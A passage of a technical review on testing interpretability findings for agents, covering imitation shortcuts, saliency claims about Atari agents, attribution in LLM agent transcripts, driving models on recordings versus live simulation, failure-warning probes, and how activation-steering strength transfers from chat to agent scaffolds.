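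Later work found the same problem when no light or number had been added. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies imitators that receive several past observations, from which they can infer and repeat their last action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case that more data cannot fix, because part of the network can match a term in its training target exactly by copying an input. It also lists a related problem, in which vision-language-action models tie actions to camera viewpoints and neglect the instruction. Each case has needed its own fix or expensive help from a live expert, and no fix has been shown to work on another case.

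### Claims about Atari agents

An attribution for the brake-light network would correctly give the light a large weight, but problems arise when a researcher uses that weight to explain what the agent is doing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims in 11 papers that relied on saliency maps of game-playing agents. In all 46, researchers took a highlighted region to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further evidence.

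They tested three hypotheses of their own instead of those 46 claims. One was a popular idea about the game Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They edited the state of the games themselves instead of blurring the picture. None of the three held up as stated.

In Breakout, the map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at such gaps. If so, a gap elsewhere should be highlighted too. When Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting grew weaker in one direction and stronger in the other. When they moved the ball and paddle too, the highlighting did not follow the gap. This counts against a general ability to recognise gaps, but they measured the highlighting, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still aim at gaps in some positions.

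The second hypothesis concerned Amidar, a maze game with enemies. Saliency maps seemed to highlight enemies more when they were near the player, as if the agent were watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies showed a clear correlation between distance and saliency (−0.275). When the researchers moved the enemies, that correlation shrank to −0.028, and none of the five enemies showed a significant correlation.

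The third test used live runs. In Amidar, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. The researchers changed the score in four ways while the agent played, for example by fixing it or resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, but the maps highlighted the score about as strongly as before. The size of the change in saliency correlated only weakly with the size of the change in reward (0.04 to 0.27).

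The maps were partly right in this case, since they highlighted the score and changing the score did harm the agent's play. But like the brake light, the score is also a trace of the agent's past actions. Since Amidar is deterministic, an agent could use its score to tell how far it had come along a memorised route. The drop in reward could mean that the agent was doing this, or that it was thrown off by scores it had never seen at that point in the game, and a saliency map can't distinguish the two explanations.

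### Two sources for one fact

*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) combines edits to single decisions with live runs in a protocol called LOOKOUT. The agents are language models that play ALFWorld, a set of text games about household tasks such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, the agent reads a description of what is in front of it and a list of permitted actions. The list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when that cabinet contains the bowl, so the agent can find the bowl without reading the description.

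Success rates don't show which source an agent uses. A script solved all 134 games in a set of unfamiliar rooms by searching places in a fixed order and checking only whether the target was there. It solved them all whether it read the description or the list.

For the single-decision tests, Chen and Chen took 1,376 saved states and edited the description, the list or both so that the correct next action changed. Responsiveness is the resulting change in the probability of that action, counted as positive if it moves in the right direction. A score of 1 means the agent fully follows the edit, and 0 means the agent ignores it. For the live runs, they emptied every description or added false "take" actions to the list. The table covers four agents trained from versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using the reinforcement learning methods PPO, GRPO and GiGPO.

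| Agent | Responsiveness: description | Responsiveness: list | Normal success | Empty descriptions | False list entries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 50.7% | 25.4% | 42.5% | 9.7% |
| GRPO, 1.5B | 0.31 | 0.34 | 60.5% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 6.7% |
| GiGPO, 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.44 | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% |
| GiGPO, 7B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% |

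All three smaller agents responded more to edits of the list than to edits of the description, but in live runs, emptying the descriptions reduced their success more than adding false entries to the list did. This difference may not be due to feedback, because the live tests did not damage the two sources equally. Emptying a description removes everything in it, while adding false entries to the list leaves the true ones in place.

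The last column gives clearer evidence of what single-source tests miss. The 7B agent lost 17 points without descriptions and 8 with false list entries, but 68 when both changes were made. Each source could largely replace the other, so testing one at a time greatly understated how much the agent needed the information they shared. Removing the list altogether would have overstated this need. Every agent failed every game without the list, partly because it also supplies the exact names of actions and objects, such as "coffeetable" written as one word.

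Another experiment shows more directly that an input can have little effect on the current decision even when the event it reports affects later ones. When Chen and Chen replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens", the 7B agent hardly changed its next action, with a responsiveness of 0.03. An attribution for that decision would suggest that the agent ignores failure. In live runs where 30% of its attempts to handle objects silently failed, it immediately repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. But its success rate fell only from 91.8% to 87.3%, because it discovered most failures later, when it could not carry out its next action. This took 7.4 extra steps per game. The success rate of the script, which never checks whether its actions worked, fell from 100% to 33.6%.

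A false hint about the target's location had a much larger effect. The 7B agent went to the named place first in every game, and its success fell by 27 points. One wasted visit can't explain that drop when the agent has up to 50 steps, so the hint must also have affected later decisions. These agents had probably never seen false hints, silent failures or misleading lists in training, so the live results reflect both context shift and feedback. Each agent also played each game only once per condition.

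### Finding the cause in a transcript

For agents that write and read text, the parts to be scored are usually earlier messages. *The Why Behind the Action* reveals a finished transcript to the model one part at a time. It scores part C_i by how much it raises the log-probability of the final action a:

gain = log p(a | C_1, …, C_i) − log p(a | C_1, …, C_(i−1))

In one of its eight test cases, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The largest gain comes from an earlier message in which the user reports that an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice, paid for itself. That message plausibly explains the recommendation, but because the transcript stays fixed, the method can't show what the assistant would have written between that point and the recommendation if the user had never sent it.

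Methods of this kind do worse when the cause is further back. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, collected 1,351 agent runs and labelled the main cause of one action in each. They then tested the gain method and a leave-one-out method, which deletes each part in turn and measures how much less likely the action becomes. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first.

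| Action to explain | Method | Cause immediately before | Cause further back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Gain | 41.3% | 30.1% |
| Unsafe action | Leave-one-out | 85.2% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | Gain | 18.0% | 12.7% |
| Refusal | Leave-one-out | 94.6% | 44.6% |

Longer histories contain more candidates, which explains some of the drop. Leave-one-out can also fail because the agent may have repeated the deleted information in its later messages, as the web agent did when it recovered a corrupted selector from its history. Language models drafted the labels and people reviewed them, so a method counts as right when it agrees with a judgement about the cause, not with the result of rerunning the agent.

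*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step can have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, because it changed what the agent chose later. To estimate the total effect, the paper favors redrawing the step from the agent's own policy over deleting it, since deletion leaves a history that the agent would not normally produce. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) measures part of this effect in conversations. It changes one of the model's earlier turns and reruns the model's later turns, but keeps the user's recorded messages, so it captures how the model reacts to its own words but not how the user would react. For search agents, *Bridge Evidence* reports that a document's usefulness on a static measure does not predict its causal usefulness over a whole search.

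Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly in *From Features to Actions* that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose failures in agent runs, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They had a language model mark each of 50 airline-booking runs for six kinds of error, trained a separate formula to predict success from the marks, and applied an attribution method to that formula. The scores therefore explain the formula's predictions, not the agent's decisions. The marks themselves were informative, since the agent succeeded in 37.5% of runs marked as losing track of the state of the task, compared with 73.5% of the others.

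### Changed instructions for robots

In robotics, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used attributions to find where π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 process language. They took 10,000 time steps from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions. They used synonyms, more general words, reversed directions ("left" for "right"), objects absent from the scene, or no instruction at all. For each layer of the part that generates movements, they estimated the effect of restoring the original activations:

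estimated effect = (original activations − altered activations) · gradient

The gradient is of the model's prediction error, calculated on the altered input. This method, called attribution patching, takes much less computation than activation patching, which requires a new run of the model for every layer.

By this estimate, reversed directions had the largest effects in both models, mainly in early layers. Naming an absent object had little effect. Changed verbs affected π0.5 slightly more than changed nouns did, and the opposite was true for GR00T.

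Wulff and Cangelosi then checked the estimates against activation patching on some of the layers. For GR00T the two agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. When directions were reversed, the estimates for several π0.5 layers were close to zero or slightly positive, while patching gave clearly negative effects. Gradients approximate the effects of small changes, and swapping "left" for "right" may not be a small change. The π0.5 attributions therefore failed to explain even single outputs, which involve no feedback.

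The study did not test any of its findings in live runs, which it leaves to future work. Live runs would distinguish a robot that correctly reached for the right-hand plate after the change from one that reached for nothing. The static scores would be equally bad for both, because the study always measured error against the original demonstration. The results therefore show that a word affects the robot's movement, but not that the robot understands the word.

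### Which uses go beyond one decision

Attribution scores are meant to explain only one output, so it is unfair to fault them for not explaining a whole episode. In the first braking example, a weight of 0.1 for the pedestrian is exactly right at step 20. A single-decision score is also enough to warn a developer that a driving network depends on a dashboard light. But the π0.5 example shows that even an explanation of one output needs to be checked with an intervention.

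Many uses of attributions make claims that go beyond a single output. Atrey and colleagues suggest writing such claims in three parts: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to represent something, so it behaves in a certain way. An attribution supports only the first part, and 40 of the 46 claims in their survey went further. Using attributions to find the step that caused a failure, or to predict how an agent would perform if an input were removed, also goes beyond a single output. Anyone who made that prediction for the 7B agent in ALFWorld from its response to the failure message would have been misled.

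Sometimes a researcher can combine single-step scores into an explanation of the episode. In the braking example, the pedestrian adds 0.1 directly at each step, and 0.9 of the existing pressure carries over to the next, so the total effect after n steps is

0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 1 − 0.9^n

For n = 20, the sum gives 0.88, which is correct. It works because the example specifies exactly how each action changes the next input. When an agent chooses between two links, its next input switches from one page to another with no small changes in between, so the researcher has to let the agent follow each link and compare what happens.

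## Do driving findings from recorded footage hold when the model drives?

Driving models have established benchmarks that use recorded footage and others in which the model drives, so researchers can compare the two directly. A driving model takes camera images, and often the car's speed and a route or turn command, and returns a steering angle or a planned path for the next few seconds. NAVSIM, the main static benchmark for comparing such models, takes one frame from a recorded human drive and scores the model's plan for the next four seconds. Its second version also has the model plan from views near where the human driver was four seconds later, but the model's first plan has no effect on those views.

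Researchers use simulators for live runs. CARLA draws its scenes with a game engine. The newer simulated benchmarks HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey reconstruct theirs from recordings of real drives.

### Early comparisons

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, studied PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that computes a steering angle from one front-camera image. To find the objects that guide it, they averaged the activation maps in each layer, enlarged the top map to match the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this down to the image. The result highlighted lane markings, parked cars and roadside bushes.

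The PilotNet researchers then tested the map by shifting the highlighted regions, plus a 30-pixel margin around them, sideways in 200 recorded images while leaving the rest in place. The steering angle changed in proportion to the shift, and almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is better evidence than the map alone, but they didn't use the new steering angles to steer a car. PilotNet had kept its lane in separate road tests, but those measured how well it drove, not whether the highlighted objects guided it.

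*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared models' errors on recordings with how well the models drove live. Errors and driving quality did not necessarily correlate, and two models with identical errors could drive very differently. Carefully choosing the recordings and the error measure improved the correlation.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeated the comparison on a harder simulated benchmark. Two error measures designed to track success in live driving correlated at only 0.22 and 0.56 with the Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for violations. The distance between the model's planned end point and the human driver's correlated more strongly, and the paper's own measure reached 0.69, which leaves about half of the variation in the score unexplained. The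 paper suggests the older measures seemed to work well in 2018 because the tests then were very simple.

### Models that turn on recordings but not at junctions

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested six released models and one of their own on 269 ordinary right-angle turns in the three newer simulators. Four of the released models also had scores on NAVSIM. On 2,406 NAVSIM frames where the human driver was turning, 86% to 95% of these models' plans broke no rules and turned at least half as far as the driver did. In the simulators, the same four models passed 9% to 68% of the turns, even though the standard for passing was looser.

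| Model | NAVSIM score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 8.9% | 33.3% | 68.1% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13.2% | 37.8% | 54.3% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 41.9% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54.2% | 40.6% | 51.3% |
| Replay of the human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89.4% | 88.0% |

The four models rank in the reverse of their NAVSIM order on AlpaSim, while the top two stay the same on HUGSIM. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, and models tend to do best in the simulator their developers report on or train in, which is AlpaSim for garage and HUGSIM for WA-JEPA and DrivoR. The ranking therefore depends on the simulator as well as on whether the test is live, but the drop from NAVSIM appears in all three simulators.

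NAVSIM's frames are also easier. In about half of them the car is already turning, and nearly every plan continues the turn. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models could score well on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, by extrapolating the car's current motion. They also cite evidence that static and live scores rank planners differently on the nuPlan benchmark. In a simulated test with stopped, oncoming and crossing vehicles, the models UniAD and VAD collided in 89% and 93% of runs. In another study, covering 28 kinds of dangerous event, the best of 20 learned models handled 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a planner with hand-written rules. Gains on recordings did not reliably carry over to these events.

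To find out why models fail turns, Gao and colleagues placed the car at eight slightly different starts before each HUGSIM turn. For most models, 23% to 41% of the turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others. The successful and failed drives looked alike on the approach but diverged inside the junction, where the failing car's heading drifted. Most models corrected such drift on straight roads, so this problem is more specific than the general worry about compounding errors.

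They then rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction, in the direction that hurt each model. This made three models fail 22 of 88 turns that they otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. In other trials, they tried to rescue 71 failed turns by rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°. This rescued 36 of them, while rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued three.

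Two driving models can easily have the same average error on recorded footage but differ in whether they correct their own drift. On a recorded frame, the car is on the human driver's path, so a plan rotated by 1° is about 35 cm off at a distance of 20 m, whether it points left or right. In a live run, a car that already points too far left needs the rotation to the right, and a rotation to the left would turn it further off course.

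Part of the failure comes from feedback. Inside junctions, 2% to 3% of garage's plans went wrong at positions from the human drives, compared with 12% at positions garage had reached itself. The 12% is imprecise because it represents 8 of 69 plans, from only seven turns. Gao and colleagues found further evidence when they adapted a lane-keeping model partly with examples from its own simulated driving, each labelled with the path back to the lane. When they left those examples out of training, the model's success rate on turns was 9 to 15 percentage points lower, depending on the simulator.

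Artificial disturbances were a poor substitute for the model's own errors. After further training on cars pushed off course, the model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, while a model trained equally long without them recovered from 14. But without pushes, it passed no more turns than the other model. A live test can also mislead if the researcher creates errors the model wouldn't make.

### Which inputs the plan depends on

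The route mattered in live runs, although it had seemed almost irrelevant on recordings. Gao and colleagues compared garage with an earlier version trained without a route. The two scored within 0.5 points of each other on NAVSIM, which uses recordings. In live runs, the share of turns passed was lower for the version without a route, by 7 percentage points on AlpaSim, 19 on Odyssey and 29 on HUGSIM. Other differences in training may account for some of the gap, but the car without a route often went straight on or turned the wrong way.

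NAVSIM did not detect this because a car that plans to go straight when it should turn usually stays on the road for the next four seconds. In one example, the straight plan scored 0.95 and the turning plan 0.98. A different static measure would have given some warning. On frames just before the driver began to turn, 83% of the plans made without a route were turns, compared with 92% to 97% for the other models tested.

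Two other findings about inputs did hold in live runs. On NAVSIM frames, DrivoR followed its turn command mainly at low speed. Below 3 m/s, a command to go straight removed most turns, while from 5 m/s most plans followed the driver's path even under the opposite command. In HUGSIM, DrivoR was travelling at a median of 8.6 m/s when it reached the junctions where it failed to turn. When Gao and colleagues gave it a false speed reading of 2 m/s on 110 missed turns, it turned on 63 of them and passed 33. Raising the reading by the same amount led to one pass. The speed reading was therefore a real cause of the missed turns, but slowing the car was not a simple fix. Actually slowing it to 2.5 m/s produced turns on the same 63 but only 13 passes, because the car stalled or swung into the kerb.

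The turn command has little effect on WA-JEPA's plans. Changing "left" to "right" on saved inputs moved the end of its plan by less than 1° at T-junctions, while the same change turned UniAD's and AutoVLA's plans by about 80°. The command did clearly affect activations after the last block of the network, as much as a 1 m/s change in speed did. But only the speed change altered the plan's heading, so the command is another signal that a probe could probably read but the output hardly uses. This weakness barely shows on recordings, because the images usually reveal the turn. With the command set to "straight", the plan still followed the recorded turn on 279 of 300 test turns. In live runs on Odyssey, WA-JEPA took the correct exit at 86% of junctions with only one possible exit and at 65% of those with a choice.

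### Features tested only on recordings

The studies that use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on driving models have not gone as far. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) trained SAEs on two models, GTRS and iPad, that generate or list many possible paths, score them and choose the best. GTRS has separate outputs for risks such as collisions and leaving the road. Motzkus and Bernhard placed an SAE with 256 features just before those outputs and measured how each feature affected them. They found one feature with a negative influence on several outputs and two others closely correlated with it, and set all three to zero.

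| GTRS on NAVSIM | Overall score | Stays on the road | Avoids at-fault collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With SAE | 0.496 | 0.746 | 0.918 | 0.638 |
| With SAE, three features at zero | 0.593 | 0.875 | 0.972 | 0.538 |

Without the SAE, GTRS scored 0.524, so the edited model also beat the original. Motzkus and Bernhard report improved "closed-loop behavior", but they measured it on NAVSIM, a static test that they describe as open-loop.

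The gain may also depend less on what the three features represent than it seems. A larger SAE with 1,024 features scored 0.552 with no features set to zero, so an untargeted change to the activations could also raise the score. A comparison with random sets of three features would help test this. The edited model also chose more cautious paths, and NAVSIM penalises lack of progress only within its short window. Over a whole drive, caution might prevent collisions or leave the car stuck. In the HUGSIM trials by Gao and colleagues, one model stalled on 30% of its scored starts.

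Motzkus and Bernhard found that features for a car directly ahead affected the model's score for obeying traffic lights, probably because the two often appear together in the recordings. A model that relies on this relationship could do well behind other cars and badly at an empty junction, much like the network that braked when its dashboard light was on. This relationship would also be worth testing live.

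Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small planner that uses one camera, the car's past motion and the intended direction. They trained it on 250,000 samples from Waymo's recorded drives, then trained SAEs on its activations. Groups of features that were active together identified the intended direction with 98.3% accuracy, though this is less impressive because the direction is one of the planner's inputs. To test whether the features also depended on the image, the researchers combined 9,000 images with three directions and two motion histories. The image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs explained another 18.5%.

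They next used an image-editing model to turn green lights red, or to add stop signs and pedestrians, while holding the other inputs fixed. In one example, the red light changed several features, and the planned path went from driving on to stopping. But strengthening a feature directly often didn't have the effect the edits suggested. The effect on braking had the expected sign in 61% of cases, compared with about half by chance, and the correlation between the two measurements was only 0.172.

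The SAE features helped choose better paths. The planner proposes 50 paths and scores them, and Gagvani and colleagues trained a small extra network to correct the scores. With SAE features as input, this network cut the average distance between the chosen path and the human one by 3.44%, which is about 5 cm if the original average was the planner's overall 1.40 m. It achieved 80% of that improvement with the raw activations as input, and a 2.86% cut with a new encoder of the same size trained for the purpose. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding a correction, and the SAE's own contribution was well under one percentage point. Gagvani and colleagues say they ran no live tests, so it is unknown whether any of these features steers a moving car as expected.

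*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, by Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), covers models that predict both the upcoming scene and the car's path. Changing selected features prevented simulated collisions in two scenes. The researchers picked both scenes from the data they used for fitting, so the result shows that such an intervention can work, but not how often it would or whether a car could keep driving with those features changed.

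### Warnings during live drives

Probes have worked while the model was driving, at least as passive monitors. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) let three models, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, drive 220 routes in the CARLA simulator and recorded their activations. They trained linear probes on 132 routes to predict whether the model would collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave the route within the next two seconds. They used another 44 routes to choose settings and the last 44 to test the probes.

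These models keep separate activations for nearby road users, the car itself and parts of the map. The probe gives each of these N elements a score ℓ_n and combines them as

log[(e^(ℓ_1) + e^(ℓ_2) + … + e^(ℓ_N)) / N]

This lets one dangerous element stand out. If 99 elements score 0 and one scores 8, the ordinary average is 0.08, but the formula gives 3.4.

The probes' AUROC was 0.833 for DriveTransformer, 0.868 for UniAD and 0.853 for VAD. A monitor that only measured how much the model's recent plans and controls had changed scored 0.715, 0.751 and 0.810, respectively. Without retraining, the probes scored from 0.807 to 0.923 on 220 new routes.

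The probes' advantage as alarms was less consistent. When Liang and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance, the probe warned of 43.7% of DriveTransformer's failures, while the simpler monitor warned of 60.1% and raised slightly fewer false alarms. The probe caught more failures than the monitor for the other two models. A false-alarm rate near 5% means about three seconds of false warnings per minute of safe driving.

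The probes were trained on live runs, so their success doesn't show that a probe trained on human recordings would work. The warnings also didn't affect the driving. If a car braked at each warning, it would reach situations that weren't in the probes' training data, and no one has tested the probes in those situations.

### Shortcuts in altered scenes

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) looked for shortcuts in a planner that receives a list of objects and a simple road map instead of camera images, which makes it easy to move or delete one object. The planner learned by imitating a rule-based driver in CARLA. It drove well in live runs, completing 83.8% of the short scenarios in one benchmark, but on much longer routes it scored less than half as high as the driver it imitated.

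In most of the shortcut tests, Gerstenecker and colleagues altered a static scene and read off the planned path. When they moved roadworks to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if they were in its own lane. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign, it planned to drive straight through. In four scenes with oncoming traffic, they rotated the car as if it had begun to overtake. Once the rotation reached about 10° to 15°, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed despite the traffic. The rule-based driver only began to overtake when the road was clear, so the planner had apparently learned that a rotated car means a clear road. These tests show what the planner would do next in each scene, but not how often its own driving would lead it into such scenes.

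One failure did depend on the planner's actions changing its later inputs. In a scenario where a parked car pulls out, the planner recognised the arrangement of parked cars and braked before anything moved. CARLA times the parked car's exit using the approaching car's speed, so braking early delayed it. The planner's car then came closer to the parked car than it had in training. At distances below 6 m, the planner predicted 36 km/h, and the cars collided. On recordings, braking just before a car pulls out would look like good anticipation.

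### Artefacts of the simulators

That collision also supports an objection to live tests in simulation, because a real parked car wouldn't wait for a signal based on another car's speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that some of the failures they found may be specific to CARLA or to the driver they imitated. The failures to turn could likewise come from poor images or unrealistic steering.

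Gao and colleagues checked the rendered images by comparing the model garage's plans on rendered and real frames at the positions of the human drives. The plans were wrong in 4 of 182 cases on rendered frames and 5 of 182 on real ones, so poor rendering doesn't explain garage's failures near the recorded path. But the researchers checked only one model in one simulator, and image quality may fall when a car strays further from that path. Some models also received views that they had to construct from cameras in other positions, with parts left black.

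The steering software matters more. In each simulator, this controller turns the model's plan into movements of the car. When Gao and colleagues took 12 Odyssey turns that their own model had passed and replaced the controller with one like AlpaSim's, the model passed only six. Whether a model passes a turn therefore depends on the controller as well, just as an agent's score depends on its scaffold.

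Traffic can also distort the overall score. A replay of the human drives scored 0.88 on HUGSIM's scenarios without added vehicles and 0.15 on those with them, because the replay could not react to the vehicles. WA-JEPA and garage had the same overall HUGSIM score, 0.46, although one passed 68% of turns and the other 51%. A researcher who used the overall score to judge an intervention on turning could miss its effect.

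These artefacts make it risky to treat a pass rate from one simulator as a model's success rate on the road, but they matter less for comparisons within a simulator. Gao and colleagues used the same renderer and controller for plans rotated in the correct direction and plans rotated at random, so the renderer and controller can't easily explain why the first set corrected half of the failed turns and the second almost none. Motzkus and Bernhard could test their three features in the same way, by comparing them with random features in the same simulator and counting completed turns as well as collisions.

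## Does a steering strength set on fixed prompts keep its effect?

Researchers usually choose a steering strength by trying several on a fixed set of prompts and keeping one that changes the behaviour without making the output incoherent. But an agent's prompts are longer and have a different format, and a robot's situation changes with every movement, so the chosen strength may be too weak or too strong.

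A dose-response curve shows how the effect depends on strength. It plots the steering strength α against the share of outputs that change. In the simplest case, almost nothing changes at low strengths, then the share climbs and levels off. The midpoint m is the strength at which the share is halfway between its lowest and highest levels. One formula for such a curve is

share changed = α^s / (α^s + m^s)

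where s sets the steepness. At α = m the share is one half. If the midpoint moves when a model is used as an agent, the same effect needs a different strength. If the top of the curve drops, no strength may produce the old effect.

### Chat against a tool-using scaffold

Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, fitted curves of this kind to six open-weight language models in two settings. The models received the same tasks either as ordinary chat messages or inside a ReAct scaffold, a common format in which a model alternates between written thoughts, tool calls and tool replies. The steering directions came from chat prompts and changed how often the model declined requests. Pinto tested the same range of strengths in both settings, with up to 200 tasks per test.

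The midpoint rose from 4.84 in chat to 5.85 in the agent on Llama-3.1-8B, but fell from 33.0 to 20.6 on Qwen2.5-7B. A strength that worked well in chat could therefore be too weak for the Llama agent and too strong for the Qwen agent. The table shows all the results that Pinto counted. The units differ between models, so only the signs of the changes are comparable.

| Model | Aim of steering | Change in midpoint | 95% interval |
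|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Decline more | +1.0 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Decline more | −12.4 | −13.7 to −10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Decline less | −10.9 | −15.8 to −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Decline less | −5.5 | −7.9 to −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Decline more | −0.2 | −1.3 to 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Decline more | −886 | −945 to −806 |

The midpoint clearly fell in three models and rose only in Llama. The evidence for that rise also depends on which strengths are included. When Pinto left out the highest ones, as a stricter rule required, the estimate was +1.35 but its interval just included zero. There is therefore much stronger evidence that midpoints move than that they move in both directions.

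Pinto excluded two other results. One was for OLMo-2-7B, steered to decline more. At a strength of 43, steering left none of the 200 chat outputs and only two of the agent outputs coherent. The fitted curves showed the midpoint rising by 20.4, but the strengths at which the measured shares crossed the halfway level showed it falling by 3.6. Counting the fitted value would have helped Pinto's case by adding a second, larger rise. The other was for Starling-7B, where the two methods also disagreed about whether the midpoint rose or fell. Before comparing the methods, Pinto had decided to exclude any result unless both midpoints lay below the strength at which the steering direction separated the two settings no better than random directions did.

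### Why a ratio at one strength misleads

The first version of the paper summarised each model by dividing the effect of steering in the agent by its effect in chat. This ratio ranged from 0.43 for Yi-1.5-9B to 2.00 for Gemma-2-9B. Pinto now argues that the ratio can't show how far the curve has moved, because it depends on the steering strength at which it is measured.

The formula above illustrates the problem. With Qwen2.5-7B's two midpoints and s = 5, it gives these values:

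| Strength | Changed in chat | Changed in agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.6 | 9% | 50% | 5.8 |
| 33.0 | 50% | 91% | 1.8 |
| 60.0 | 95% | 99.5% | 1.05 |

The curves are the same in every row, but the ratio falls from 5.8 to nearly 1. With Llama's midpoints, the formula gives a ratio of 0.98 at a strength of 12. Someone who tested only high strengths would conclude that steering carries over almost perfectly in both models, even though their midpoints moved in opposite directions.

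Similar overlaps occur in the real data. Pinto compared cases where the midpoint rose with cases where it fell, and the intervals for the ratios overlapped in nine of the 80 comparisons. All nine involve Llama, because the midpoint rose for no other model.

Predicting the shift would save a lot of testing. Pinto tried to do this from measurements taken before the model generates any text, and the predictions correctly ordered the first four models, and then five. This was weak evidence, since four models have only 24 possible orders. Before testing Gemma-3-12B, Pinto recorded a prediction that its midpoint would rise, and by more than Llama's relative to activation size, but it fell by 886.

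Neither activation size nor a weakening of the push inside the network explains why Llama's midpoint was higher in the agent than in chat. Activations were 9% to 14% smaller in the agent, so a fixed push was relatively larger there, which should have lowered the midpoint in every model. Each unit of strength also moved Llama's activations about 19% further in the agent, so the push wasn't lost on its way through the network, and this too should have lowered the midpoint.

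The study mainly measures context shift, because the tools were dummies with fixed replies that the agent's actions could not change. In an earlier experiment, steering throughout produced an effect of 47.5 percentage points. Steering only before the first tool reply produced 42.0 points, and steering only after it produced none. The scaffold's format therefore seems to matter more than the tool replies, although the outcome may already have been settled by the time they arrived. Part of the shift may also come from an instruction encouraging the model to comply, which was in the chat prompt but not the agent prompt.

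Pinto recommends remeasuring the whole curve in the setting where the model will be used, but this still gives a single strength for the entire run.

### Adjusting the push while the arm moves

A constant steering strength works poorly for a robot arm because the right strength changes during the task. An arm that has to lift a mug higher than usual should do so on the way to the microwave, but not while putting the mug inside. Babu and colleagues therefore developed CTRL-STEER, which replaces the constant strength that Häon and colleagues used with one that changes at every step.

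Their simpler version uses a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. Let c_t be the current height or speed of the robot's hand and c* the desired value, so that the error is e_t = c* − c_t. The steering strength is

α_t = K_P·e_t + K_I·(e_0 + e_1 + … + e_t) + K_D·(e_t − e_(t−1))

The first term is proportional to the current error, so the push weakens as the hand approaches the desired height. On its own, this term usually leaves the hand short of that height. Suppose the unsteered model moves the hand a fifth of the way back to 20 cm at every step, and the steering moves it a fifth of the way towards the desired 30 cm. The hand settles at 25 cm, where the two movements cancel.

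The second term, the integral, adds up the errors so far. While the hand stays too low, the sum and the push keep growing. The third term, the derivative, depends on how fast the error is changing. If the hand is rising quickly towards its target, the error is shrinking, so this term is negative and weakens the push before the hand overshoots.

Babu and colleagues set K_P to 4, K_I to 0.5 and K_D to 1. If the error has just fallen from 0.5 to 0.3 and the errors so far sum to 4, the three terms are 1.2, 2.0 and −0.2, which add up to a strength of 3.0. They kept the strength between 0 and 20. For height, the target was twice the hand's starting height, which the unsteered robot never exceeded.

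A PID controller works only if stronger steering moves the hand the right way. If the effect is reversed, as when clamping a feature moved π0.5 in the direction opposite to the feature's label, the error grows and the controller steers harder in the wrong direction. The controller also applies one strength to all ten selected neurons, even though the selection procedure looks for words that include both "up" and "down".

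The second version can set each neuron separately. It is a small network trained by reinforcement learning, and its inputs are the ten neurons' activations, their latest changes, the previous strengths and the share of the episode that has passed. At each step it earns

reward = steering reward + λ × task reward

where the steering reward is the hand's current height or speed, the task reward depends on completing the task, and λ sets the balance between them. Babu and colleagues trained a separate network for each task and started it from the PID controller's output. Without that start, success fell from 75% to 65%.

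The table averages their results for OpenVLA over the four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Steering | Success, height | Mean height | Success, speed | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
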